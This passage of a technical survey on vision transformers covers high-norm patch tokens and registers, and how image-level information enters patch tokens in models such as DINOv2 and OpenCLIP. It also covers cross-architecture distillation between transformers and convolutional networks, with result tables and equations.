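| Training | ImageNet k-NN (%) | Depth accuracy on NYUv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO and iBOT, random mask | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| Boundary patches added to the mask, iBOT target only | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| Boundary patches added to the mask, boundary target only at those patches | 81.8 | 84.4 |
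| Boundary patches added to the mask, both targets | 82.0 | 84.7 |

Changing the mask alone had no benefit. With the boundary mask, replacing the iBOT target at the boundary patches raised depth accuracy by 3.2 points and did not harm classification. The iBOT target is poorly suited to these patches because a patch that is half ear and half grass has no single correct meaning, though the position of the edge is well defined.

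The table doesn't include a model trained with the boundary target and an ordinary random mask, so the large improvement could come from the target alone or from the target and the mask together. Predicting boundaries at randomly hidden patches might work just as well.

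## Experiments on how image-level information enters patch tokens

In the long DINOv3 run, patch tokens gradually became more similar to the class token while their norms (the lengths of their vectors) stayed stable. Other large models change more abruptly, with a few patch tokens becoming several times longer than the rest and carrying information about the whole image. To find out how this happens, researchers have added tokens to networks, moved activations from one token to another and blocked parts of the attention. Their results suggest a fairly consistent sequence of events, but the researchers disagree about why training produces it.

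### High-norm patch tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty background. DINOv2 also did poorly with LOST, a method that uses a network's features to locate objects without labels, although the original DINO works well with it. The spots were patch tokens whose vectors had very large norms. In the 40-layer DINOv2 ViT-g, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.4% had norms above 150. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training.

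They usually sit on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain grass in the photograph of the dog. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what they contain:

| Token | Own position (%) | Pixel error (lower is better) | Aircraft model (%) | ImageNet class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patch | 41.7 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 65.8 |
| High-norm patch | 22.8 | 25.2 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
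| Class token | – | – | 87.3 | 86.0 |

A high-norm token on the lawn would therefore carry less information about the grass than its neighbours do, and more about the dog's breed. The gap on ImageNet is small here, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on DINOv2 ViT-g and found a larger one, with 68.3% for high-norm patches and 50.0% for normal ones.

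Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained networks learn to reuse tokens with redundant content for storing and processing information about the whole image.

### Which models have them

| Model | Training | Sizes with high-norm patches | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Image-level and patch-level self-distillation | L, H, g | Tiny, S, B |
| OpenCLIP | Matching images with captions | B, L, H, G | – |
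| DeiT-III | Labels, with mixing augmentations | S, M, B, L, H | – |
| DINO | Image-level self-distillation | – | S, B |
| MAE | Pixels of hidden patches | – | L |

Model size matters within DINOv2, but it does not explain all the results in the table. Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's base model as in its much larger ViT-H.

They also argue that a bright spot in an attention map is not always a high-norm token, because DINOv2 ViT-L had bright spots at tokens without high norms. They measured norms after the final block, which may explain the mismatch, since other researchers have found that the highest norms in this model drop sharply in that block.

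MAE is the only model in the table without an image-level loss. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is why its feature maps are clean. (MAE's high-variance features are a different phenomenon, because they occur in all its tokens and not just in a few.)

### Registers, trained and untrained

If networks reuse patches because they lack storage, giving them extra storage should stop the reuse. Darcet and colleagues retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, which are extra learned tokens that are processed in every layer alongside the class token and discarded at the output. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models, and a single register was enough to remove them from DINOv2. A probe on that register identified aircraft models with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in the model without registers, so the register had evidently taken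 over their role.

The other patch tokens hardly changed. A probe predicted their positions with 66.3% accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8% in one with them. Registers mainly repair a small number of tokens, and the benefit depends on how much those tokens matter for the task. With registers, DINOv2's segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU. LOST needs smooth feature maps, and its success rate with DINOv2 on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below the 61.9% published for LOST with DINO. LOST's success rate with OpenCLIP fell slightly when registers were added.

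Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the high norms first appear after the MLP of layer 17 in DINOv2 ViT-L and of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. In these MLPs, fewer than 25 and fewer than 10 neurons, respectively, are consistently very active on the affected patches. The researchers copied the highest activation of each such "register neuron" to a patch of their choice and set that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the high norm to the chosen patch, while doing the same with random neurons did not.

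This let them move the high norms into an extra, untrained token, which raised LOST's success rate with DINOv2 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. But when they set the neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network evidently needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be one of the image patches.

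Moving the high norms onto a patch also removes that patch's own content from the rest of the computation. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it. In one test, such text misled the model in 50.5% of cases. After Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text.

### Where large models get their image vector

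Registers clean up attention maps, but a clean map may still not show where the attention layer's output comes from. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) studied DINOv2 models with registers. It let the class token in the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers, and used CKA to compare the results with the normal output. In the small and base models, the patches alone gave almost the same output. In the giant model, the patches alone gave a very different output, and the registers alone came closer to the normal one. For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looked clean, yet the vector collected from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the attention layer's full output.

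The giant model without registers behaves similarly, but its class token's vector is nearly complete before the last layer. The residual connection carries most of it through, and the patches add only small corrections. This experiment covers only the last layer. The information in the registers and the class token still came from patches, but in earlier layers, which the last attention map does not show.

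Lappe and Giese also resolve a disagreement about whether high-norm tokens depend on the image. An earlier study, SINDER, concluded that they do not, because these tokens are almost identical across images. The giant model's highest-norm register is also almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. However, a few very large features can make the similarity this high even when smaller features differ. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, although their second features are opposite. The normalisation before attention shrinks the very large features, and the layer can then use the smaller ones, which may differ between images.

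They attribute the effect of size to the largest models having more capacity than the task requires. Such a model can finish its image-level summary before the last layer and then needs only a few tokens to hold it.

### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

Class and patch tokens have different functions, but a standard vision transformer processes both with the same weights. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) found that trained networks still learn to separate the two. They measured the cosine similarity between class and patch tokens before and after each step of a block. Attention made the two kinds of token more alike, while the normalisation just before attention lowered their similarity to near zero or below. The similarity among patch tokens changed little.

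This normalisation, LayerNorm, rescales each token and then multiplies every feature by a learned factor that is the same for all tokens. It can still separate class tokens from patch tokens if they use different features. Suppose the class token is (10, 3, 0) and a patch token is (10, 0, 3), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.92. If the learned factor is 0.1 for the first feature and 1 for the others, the tokens become (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and their similarity falls to 0.1. (This example leaves out LayerNorm's other steps.) Marouani and colleagues found features that were large in only one type of token, especially in deeper layers.

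They then trained DINOv2 ViT-L models with separate weights for the two token types in some layers. Tokens of both types were still processed together in the same attention step. To handle high norms, all the models in the table have an attention bias, which is a learned key and value in each head that serves much the same purpose as a register. The segmentation and depth scores are each averaged over three datasets.

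| Layers with separate weights | ImageNet, linear (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation, all blocks | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Normalisation, plus queries, keys and values in the first third | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Queries, keys and values in the first third only | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Normalisation, plus MLPs in the first third | 85.1 | 65.2 | 1.189 |
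| Normalisation, plus every layer in the second half | 85.2 | 64.5 | 1.236 |

Separate normalisation improved segmentation by 1.1 points and lowered classification by 0.3 points, while adding only 0.05% more parameters. Separate queries, keys and values in the early blocks improved segmentation by another point, but only when combined with separate normalisation. Network size alone does not explain the gains, since separate MLPs add 22% more parameters and did worse than separate normalisation alone. Separating the later blocks cancelled the gain.

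The best version also raised the ADE20K mIoU of models with four registers from 45.6 to 47.5, so registers do not fully resolve the conflict between the two token types. The ADE20K gain was only 0.2 points with a ViT-B and 1.1 points with a ViT-H.

### Capping what patches take from the class token

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) looked for the path by which image-level information first reaches the patches. They followed groups of patches through DINOv2 ViT-L on 100 photographs. One group was "rogue" patches, which are background patches that receive more attention from the final class token than any patch on an object does.

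Around blocks 13 to 15, the rogue patches began to attend strongly to the class token, with a weight peaking at 0.40. Their norms rose sharply around block 17, where Jiang and colleagues found the register neurons. The class token began to attend strongly to them around blocks 18 to 20. The way the team selected the patches partly explains the last step, but not the first two. The steps occurred in the same order in DINOv2 ViT-g and OpenCLIP ViT-L.

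An early event need not be a cause, so the team capped the attention from patches to the class token in every block, without retraining. If A_iC is patch i's weight on the class token and Ω is the cap, the new weights are

$$\tilde A_{iC} = \min(A_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\tilde A_{iC}}{1-A_{iC}}$$

for every other token j. For a patch with a weight of 0.4 on the class token, a cap of 0.1 multiplies its other weights by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The class token can still attend to patches as before. These are the results for DINOv2 ViT-L:

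| Cap | Mean norm, rogue patches | Mean norm, object patches | Class token's attention to rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that, in this trained network, attention to the class token helps cause the high norms. It isn't the only cause, because the high-norm patches still have more than twice the norm of the others when this attention is blocked. In DINOv2 ViT-g, blocking it reduced the norm of such patches from 478 to 53, about the normal level. In OpenCLIP ViT-L, their norm fell only from 109 to 89, compared with about 24 for ordinary patches.

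Closing the path also improved results on dense tasks without any training. On VOC 2012, where OpenCLIP segments images by comparing patch tokens with the text of class names, its score rose from 33.4 to 40.5 mIoU. Fine-tuning with a penalty on unusually strong attention to the class token raised it to 45.1. The cap had left OpenCLIP's high norms mostly in place, so much of the damage to its patch tokens seems to be separate from those norms.

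### The recurrence behind the proposition

Ma and colleagues support their account with a proof about a simplified network. Let h_i be patch token i and h_C the class token. At each layer, they change as follows:

$$h_i' = h_i + a_{iC}h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}h_j, \qquad h_C' = 2h_C$$

The attention weights of each patch sum to one. If e_i = h_i − h_C is the difference between a patch and the class token, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

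$$e_i' = e_i + \sum_j a_{ij}e_j$$

Suppose every patch puts a weight of at least ε on the class token. Its weights on the patches then sum to at most 1 − ε, so the largest difference can grow by a factor of at most 2 − ε per layer, while the class token doubles. Relative to the class token's length, the largest difference ρ therefore shrinks:

$$\rho' \le \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho$$

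With ε = 0.1, at most 0.95²⁴, or 29%, of the original relative difference remains after 24 layers. In the limit, every patch points in the same direction as the class token.

The recurrence leaves out the MLPs, the normalisation and the learned matrices that turn tokens into values. It also assumes that the class token takes nothing from the patches and never changes direction, although its purpose in a real network is to gather information from them. The proof applies equally to any other token with these properties, such as a register. It also predicts that all patches drift towards the class token, whereas only a few develop high norms. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain which patches become rogue or why their norms jump. The register neurons explain the jump better. Recording those neurons while capping the attention would show whether information from the class token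 activates them.

### Background patches as a shortcut

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) regard high norms as a late symptom of a broader problem. Labels and captions describe a whole image and do not indicate which patches matter. Most photographs contain many background patches, and global attention lets information about the object spread into them. Shi and colleagues argue that models learn to represent the image through its background because this is easy, and they call this "lazy aggregation".

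Point-in-Box measures how often the patch token most similar to the class token lies inside the labelled box around the object.

| Training | ResNet (%) | ViT (%) | ViT with registers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Images and captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |

Adding registers removed the high norms but did not improve the score. DINO scored poorly even though it has no high norms. In a supervised ViT-B, the score was already low early in training and stayed between 42% and 44% while accuracy rose.

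When Shi and colleagues hid the half of the patches most similar to the class token, accuracy did not fall, but hiding the least similar patches reduced it sharply. This indicates that the network needs the object's patches as evidence and that the background tokens hold copies of information from those patches. The network therefore does not appear to recognise a dog by the lawn, although the word "shortcut" can suggest that it does.

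To test the role of global attention, one experiment restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S. Point-in-Box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Using larger patches in a ViT-B, which reduces the share of background tokens, similarly raised Point-in-Box from 44% to 52% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. Because both changes also made the networks worse at recognising objects, neither isolates the proposed cause.

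Shi and colleagues' remedy, LazyStrike, changes how the network forms its image vector. For each feature, it averages only the K patches whose values change least when a filter smooths each token's list of features. They expect these to be mostly object patches. Training with LazyStrike raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the supervised ViT and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. It also removed the high norms from the supervised and captioned models.

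### Which results separate the explanations

Darcet and colleagues attribute image-level information in patch tokens to a lack of storage, Ma and colleagues to an open path from the class token to the patches, and Shi and colleagues to a loss that only requires a good image vector. LazyStrike's success is consistent with all three explanations. It builds the image vector from the patch tokens instead of the encoder's class token, so the loss no longer trains a class token that patches could copy from. If the class token still passes through the encoder, it could also provide storage, as a register does.

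In LazyStrike, Shi and colleagues made a more useful comparison by training caption-matching models that differed only in K, the number of patches averaged for each feature. The model that averaged all 196 patches scored 13.5 mIoU on VOC, while the one that averaged the 98 selected for each feature scored 75.9, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The way the loss collects information from patches can explain the first model's poor patch tokens, but copying from a trained class token cannot, because neither model forms its image vector from a class token.

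In another test, Marouani and colleagues used the DINOv2 method to train CaiT, a design in which the class token joins only after the patches have passed through the main blocks. CaiT's patches cannot attend to the class token, so if Ma and colleagues are right, its patch tokens should be better. But CaiT scored 43.5 mIoU on ADE20K segmentation, compared with 45.7 for the standard design. CaiT also gives the class token only two layers to collect information, which may have caused other problems. Adding an attention bias raised CaiT's score by 1.8 points and the standard design's by 0.5. CaiT's patches may have been storing image-level information even without a class token to copy it from, but confirming this would require measuring their norms.

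Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in Swin and PVT, two hierarchical transformers that have no class token. These tokens do not have a consistent role. In PVT they are worse than normal tokens for classification, and a probe predicts their position perfectly, which would also happen if they always occupied the same place. High norms can therefore arise without a class token, but these tokens may not be the same phenomenon as the high-norm tokens in plain vision transformers.

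There is therefore good evidence that attention to the class token causes high norms in trained DINOv2 models, but weaker evidence that it explains why patch tokens come to describe the whole image, because Ma and colleagues did not train a network from scratch with that attention blocked. Under their account, such a network would have clean patch tokens. Under the storage account, some background patches should still develop high norms, and under the shortcut account, Point-in-Box should stay low.

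### The objective or the architecture?

At ViT-B size, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm patches and DINO and DINOv2 do not, which is the clearest sign that training matters. These models share an architecture but differ in training data and training length as well as loss. DINO's lack of high-norm patches is weak evidence about the effect of its loss, because the DINO models tested were no larger than ViT-B, and DINOv2 has no such patches at that size either. MAE is better evidence because it has none at ViT-L size, where DINOv2 does. This is consistent with the view that high norms require an image-level loss, but MAE is only one model and was trained on far fewer images than DINOv2.

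Most of the interventions change the architecture and keep the loss. Registers, an attention bias and separate normalisation all improved DINOv2's patch tokens, so the loss alone does not determine how much local information survives. The loss can still limit what such changes achieve. In supervised DeiT-III, separate weights raised VOC segmentation from 48.9 to 50.7 mIoU for a ViT-B but did not help a ViT-L. In both sizes, segmentation peaked midway through training and then fell, with or without separate weights. Marouani and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of a patch-level loss, but DINOv3 has such a loss and its patch features still declined without Gram anchoring.

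## Distillation between transformers and convolutional networks

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce what a trained teacher network computes. A convolutional student has no attention layers, so it must match a transformer teacher's targets using small filters. If a property of the teacher survives this transfer, a network can have it without attention, although attention may have been needed for it to develop in the first place. The disappearance of a property is harder to interpret, because the student may be too small or the distillation loss may not have compared the two networks on that property.

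### Outputs and features

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Architecture Distillation Made Simple with Redundancy Suppression*, give the two standard losses. Output distillation adds a term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = \text{CE}(p^s, y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p^t, p^s)$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the human label y, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p^s and p^t are the class probabilities of the student and teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the dog on the lawn probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "cat", while the student gives 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25. The student's cross-entropy is 0.36, the same as if it matched the teacher exactly, but the KL term is 0.32 instead of zero. The student can therefore learn from the teacher that this dog looks more like a wolf than like a cat.

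This information concerns the whole image, and fewer classes provide less of it. In *You Don't Need Aligned Representations*, Etcibasi and Cinbis (2026) distilled a small transformer into a ResNet-18 on subsets of ImageNet. Output distillation raised the student's accuracy by 2.7 points with 100 classes but only 0.6 points with ten.

Feature distillation compares vectors from inside the networks:

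$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} = \text{CE}(p^s, y) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}(\psi(f^s), f^t)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and ψ is a small trainable adapter that gives the student's features f^s the same dimensions as the teacher's features f^t. The adapter is used only during training.

The two sets of features also have different layouts. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens and a class token at every layer. A ResNet-50 has feature maps that shrink from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7, and nothing that corresponds to the class token. One can use the ResNet's 14 by 14 map, which matches the token grid, or resize both grids to a common size. Averaging over all positions and comparing one vector per image avoids the mismatch, but the loss then no longer compares features position by position.

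### Convolutional teachers

Touvron and colleagues popularised distillation into vision transformers with DeiT (2021). They added a distillation token, which passes through the network alongside the class token. The class token learns to predict the human label, and the distillation token learns to predict the teacher's top prediction. Both collect information through attention, so the teacher affects the patch tokens only indirectly. The shape token of Naseer and colleagues, described earlier, works similarly.

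Bai and colleagues used DeiT's settings to train a ViT-B with a convolutional teacher, RegNetY-16GF. ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.6%. In their test on filtered images, most of the improvement came from better use of fine detail.

The teacher's labels are only class names, but if the teacher relies on fine detail such as edges or fur to choose between similar classes, a student that uses the same detail will predict those choices more accurately. This would explain the result, though the experiment lacks a transformer teacher of similar accuracy for comparison. Fine detail was also a weakness of the ViT-B, and RandAugment and adversarial examples reduced that weakness without a convolutional teacher.

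Training a transformer to copy a convolutional teacher's features directly can greatly reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list results for FitNets, which uses the feature loss above. On CIFAR-100, a teacher from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional family, lowered the accuracy of a small Swin transformer from 72.6% to 24.1%. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet-50 teacher raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny from 72.2% to 75.8% with the same method, so a difference in architecture is not enough to make feature matching fail.

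### Transformer teachers

*Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compares convolutional and transformer teachers for output distillation. The student, a double-width ResNet-50, reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet without a teacher, 79.1% with a convolutional teacher of 82.0% accuracy, and 79.0% with a ViT-B/16 teacher of 82.2% accuracy. With teachers of nearly equal accuracy, the teacher's architecture made no visible difference to what the student gained from its outputs.

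Liu and colleagues attached two projectors to the student during training to transfer more than the teacher's final outputs. One projector uses convolutions to turn the student's feature map into queries, keys and values, then computes attention from them as a transformer would. The loss compares the result with the teacher's attention output. The method also replaces about half the entries of the student's queries, keys and values with the teacher's, which is meant to make the student more robust.

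The other projector maps each position of the student's 14 by 14 feature map to the corresponding patch token. Positions in the same 4 by 4 neighbourhood share a linear layer, which requires about 3 million weights in total. A separate layer for every position would require about 39 million (196 × 256 × 768), more than a whole ResNet-50. A third loss trains the student on altered images to produce features that a discriminator network cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

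A standard ResNet-50 trained with a ViT-L/16 teacher reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for output distillation and 76.3% without a teacher. Average precision for object detection on COCO also rose from 34.5 to 35.5, while output distillation from the same teacher gave 34.9.

The team also measured the cosine similarity between models' features after a linear projection. It was between 0.6 and 0.7 for a ViT-L/16 and other transformers, but usually below 0.55 for the ViT-L/16 and ResNets. Adding the two projectors raised the similarity for a ResNet-50 above the level between transformers. But the projectors were trained to increase this match, and they are not part of the finished student. The result shows that the teacher's features can be approximated from the student's, but not that the student represents images in the same way.

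### Simpler ways to compare features

Zhang and colleagues avoid the grid entirely by comparing one vector per image, taken just before the classifier. For a batch of images, they compute the correlation P_ij between the teacher's i-th feature and the student's j-th feature, after a small adapter. The loss pushes matching features towards a correlation of 1 and all other pairs towards 0:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSD}} = \frac{1}{D^2}\left[\sum_i (P_{ii}-1)^2 + \kappa \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij}^2\right]$$

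D is the number of features and κ is the weight of the second term. If two of the teacher's features have a correlation of 0.6, an exact copy of the teacher would still have a loss above zero. The researchers argue that the loss removes information specific to one architecture and keeps what both share, but nothing in the formula identifies such information. The method also works between two convolutional networks, with a smaller advantage.

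Etcibasi and Cinbis compare both networks with 500 random vectors, called prototypes, which stay fixed throughout training. A fixed random projection maps the teacher's features into the space of the prototypes, and a trained adapter does the same for the student's. At every position i, the similarity to prototype p_m is

$$a_m(i) = \frac{\phi(f_i)\cdot p_m}{\lVert \phi(f_i) \rVert}$$

where φ is the projection or adapter. One prototype might happen to be closer to the features of fur than to those of grass, so its map would be higher over the dog. After resizing every map to 7 by 7, the spatial loss rewards correlation between the student's map and the teacher's:

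$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1 - \text{corr}(a_m^s, a_m^t)\right]$$

M is the number of prototypes. A second loss compares the prototype similarities of the two image-level vectors. Each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the spatial loss can teach the student where the dog is, but not much about the boundary between its ear and its head.

The table compares these methods with OFA, an earlier method that converts the student's intermediate features into class scores before comparing them with the teacher's outputs.

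| Training of the student | ViT-S to ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (%) | Swin-T to ResNet-18, ImageNet (%) | DeiT-Tiny to MobileNetV2, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 74.0 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| Output distillation | 77.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| Feature distillation (FitNets) | 77.7 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| OFA | 80.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Redundancy suppression | 81.5 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Random prototypes | 84.8 | 72.0 | 72.7 |

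The methods differ widely on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet all except the two standard losses are within little more than a point of each other. Random prototypes have no consistent advantage at that scale, but their results show that the two networks do not need a learned common space. On ImageNet-100, fixed prototypes produced better students than prototypes trained along with the student, probably because the fixed ones gave the student a stable target.

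Results conflict on whether distilling features from early layers helps. With random prototypes, adding features from earlier stages lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.9% to 86.3%. With redundancy suppression, adding them raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.9% to 85.5%. In the second case, OFA's projectors first converted the features into class scores, which may have removed low-level differences between the architectures.

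The prototype method also works with a convolutional teacher, and its largest gain came from pairing one with a transformer student. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 teacher raised DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 63.9% to 81.0%. The spatial loss accounted for most of the improvement in pairings of this type. This suggests that a transformer with little training data benefits from learning where a convolutional network responds, as well as which class it predicts. DeiT-Tiny can reach higher accuracy, since one used as a teacher in the same study reached 89.7%.

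### DINOv3's convolutional students

Most of these studies test only classification, so they cannot show whether image-level or patch-level information transfers better. *DINOv3* is more informative because it distills its largest transformer into smaller transformers and ConvNeXts. The transformer students train with the same image-level and patch-level losses as the teacher.

The table compares the base-size ConvNeXt with a transformer that has nearly as many parameters (ViT-B) and one that needs about as much computation (ViT-S+). Computation is measured in billions of operations for an image 512 pixels wide. ImageNet-ReaL uses ImageNet's test photographs with revised labels, and ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of objects.

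| | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | ViT-S+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 89 | 86 | 29 |
| Computation | 81 | 216 | 79 |
| ImageNet-ReaL (%) | 89.2 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| ObjectNet (%) | 61.3 | 64.1 | 54.6 |
| ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | 46.3 | 51.8 | 48.8 |
| NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.373 | 0.399 |

The convolutional student fell further behind ViT-B on patch-level tasks than on classification. It almost matched ViT-B on ImageNet-ReaL but was 5.5 points behind in segmentation and had a 13% higher depth error, even though its depth test used larger images. It beat ViT-S+ on both classification tests but did worse on both dense ones. Even the larger ConvNeXt-L, with 198 million parameters, scored 47.8 mIoU, a point below the 29-million-parameter ViT-S+.

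Even so, a lot of patch-level quality transferred. A ConvNeXt-B trained with labels on ImageNet-22K scored only 26.5 mIoU, about 20 points below the distilled ConvNeXt-B, although it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet-ReaL at 256 pixels. The two models were also trained on different data, so the objective may not account for the whole gain. But a convolutional network can clearly have much better patch-level features than supervised training usually gives it.

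Part of the remaining gap may come from ConvNeXt's coarser grid. The last feature map of a standard ConvNeXt has one position for every 32 by 32 pixels, while these transformers have one token for every 16 by 16. A linear readout on ConvNeXt's last map would therefore have a quarter as many positions for locating the outline of a part such as an ear.

### An independent test on ultrasound images

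Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues (2026), in *UltraBench 2*, tested DINOv3's students on medical ultrasound and, in doing so, provided evidence on the grid explanation. They segmented tumours and other abnormal structures with two kinds of decoder. One builds its prediction from a single feature map or token grid, and the other combines maps from several stages of a convolutional network, including the finer early ones. These are average Dice scores over four tasks, where 1 means perfect overlap with the human outline:

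| Model and input to the decoder | Frozen network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, one token grid | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt-B, one feature map | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B, maps from several stages | 0.65 | 0.78 |

With frozen networks and the same decoder, the ConvNeXt performed far worse than the transformer. Giving the decoder features from the ConvNeXt's other stages closed most of the gap, so the network contained much of the spatial detail missing from the single feature map. This does not show that the detail came from DINOv3, because early convolutional layers would probably contain edges and textures with any teacher. The comparison also favors the ConvNeXt, since the transformer's decoder did not receive features from several layers.

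After fine-tuning, the ConvNeXt was slightly ahead even with a single map. A coarse final grid evidently does not prevent good segmentation once training can change the features there. In classification, the fine-tuned ViT-B had the higher average score on both groups of tasks, but for diagnosing disease the difference was within the margin of error (0.574 against 0.551). The larger patch-level loss in DINOv3's convolutional students is a finding about frozen features, so it may not apply to fine-tuned networks.

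### Reach, shape and masked teachers

These scores do not measure whether a convolutional student recognises objects the same way as its teacher. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used CKA to compare the layers of a ViT-S teacher with those of a MobileNetV2 student. Compared with OFA, their method made the student's middle and deep layers more similar to the teacher's, while similarity in the early layers rose in some places and fell in others. CKA cannot show which visual cues the two networks share, because high-variance features dominate the measure.

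None of the studies in this section measured the receptive field or shape bias of a convolutional student. DINOv3 provides only indirect evidence from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The distilled ConvNeXt-B classified 77.2% of these images correctly, compared with 57.3% for the supervised one. Renditions often lack an object's natural texture, so the distilled network may depend less on texture. It may also have benefited from the teacher's much larger training set, which could have included similar pictures. The cue-conflict images and visual anagrams would test texture dependence more directly.

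Similarly, none of these studies distilled a masked image modelling teacher, such as MAE or BEiT, into a convolutional network. TinyUSFM, which was distilled from a masked image model, was among the weakest models in UltraBench 2. But it is a transformer with only 5.5 million parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of how such features would transfer to a convolutional network.

The feature loss may need adjusting for an MAE teacher because some of MAE's features have very high variance but contribute almost nothing to classification. If one such feature has a standard deviation of 50 and a useful feature has a standard deviation of 1, a typical error of 2% of the first feature's standard deviation adds as much to the loss as ignoring the second feature. Training would then mostly improve the student's match to the high-variance feature. DINOv3's large model also has a few features with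 very large values that can be removed after training with little effect, and its final normalisation layer shrinks them.

A fair comparison would therefore normalise the teachers' features first. Researchers could then distil DINO and MAE teachers of the same size into identical ConvNeXts, using the same images and no labels, and test the frozen students on segmentation, patch matching and visual anagrams. If the students differed in the same ways as their teachers, those differences could not depend on attention in the finished network.
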